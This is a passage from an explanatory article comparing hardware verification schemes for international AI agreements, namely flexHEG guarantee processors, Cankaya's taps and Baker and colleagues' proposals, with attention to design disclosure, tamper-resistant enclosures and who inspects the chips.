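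The two designs are more alike than the dispute suggests, because three guarantee processors that vote and three clusters that compare results both depend on the makers not all having the same flaw or colluding. The main difference is that Cankaya lets each side use its own equipment and see everything the other's equipment sends out. Baker and colleagues fall in between. They hope both sides could vet simple taps and sensors, but they would let the Verifier supply the computers that analyse the data while the Prover controls the room they are in.

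The choice also depends on what the agreement requires. Cankaya's taps can reveal a violation, but they can't stop an accelerator from running, whereas flexHEG could. If governments want hardware that keeps enforcing the rules after one of them withdraws, they need something like flexHEG and will have to solve the problem of trust.

### Revealing a design and protecting it

To check a chip against its design, an inspector needs a copy of the design. The design's owner may refuse to share it because competitors could copy it and attackers could search it for weaknesses. Baker and colleagues think sharing it may do less harm than it seems, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip technology. This argument is unlikely to reassure a company whose latest design is still secret.

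Another option is to let a secure computer compare the design with the scans and report only whether they match. But the inspectors would need to trust that computer, which brings back the original problem. Disclosing only the security circuits is more practical, although inspectors would then have to confirm that those circuits control the rest of the chip and aren't a decoy.

FlexHEG puts the part whose design is published in a separate processor, and Cankaya's system doesn't need the accelerator's design. Both approaches are better than asking Nvidia to publish the design of a GPU. Openness may also improve the security of taps and guard processors. One expert told Baker and colleagues about a laboratory that does 90% of its attack tests on open hardware because such hardware is easier to study.

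Deciding how much to publish is harder for enclosures. Petrie and Aarne note that IBM and Private Machines publish little about how their tamper-resistant devices work, and that makers of secure hardware often rely on such secrecy. Publishing everything would help attackers prepare, but a government would be foolish to rely on a seal whose design a rival keeps secret. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some parts of a verification system and keeping others confidential. Both governments would at least have to know the whole design of a shared enclosure, even if the public didn't.

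### Inspection by the owner or by a rival

Huang objects to leaving inspection to a third party and developed his methods so that the people who rely on a device could check it themselves. But in an AI agreement, the inspectors would work for a foreign government, and the chips' owner could reasonably want protection from the inspectors' equipment.

If an owner opened a flexHEG enclosure to photograph the chips inside, the enclosure would record tampering or might even destroy them. The barrier meant to stop dishonest owners would therefore also keep honest ones from looking for a backdoor. Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling AI chips could be abused. Their main safeguard is to require several major governments to approve each rule. This protects governments from one another but does little for a company or citizen whose own government has approved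 the rule.

Owners can keep some of the control that Huang wants for them. They could examine each device before anyone seals it, and choose sealed devices at random for their own laboratory to take apart. Under Cankaya's system, they could also check everything the Verifier's equipment sends out while it is running. This arrangement fits Huang's aim better than a sealed processor that can switch off the owner's chips.
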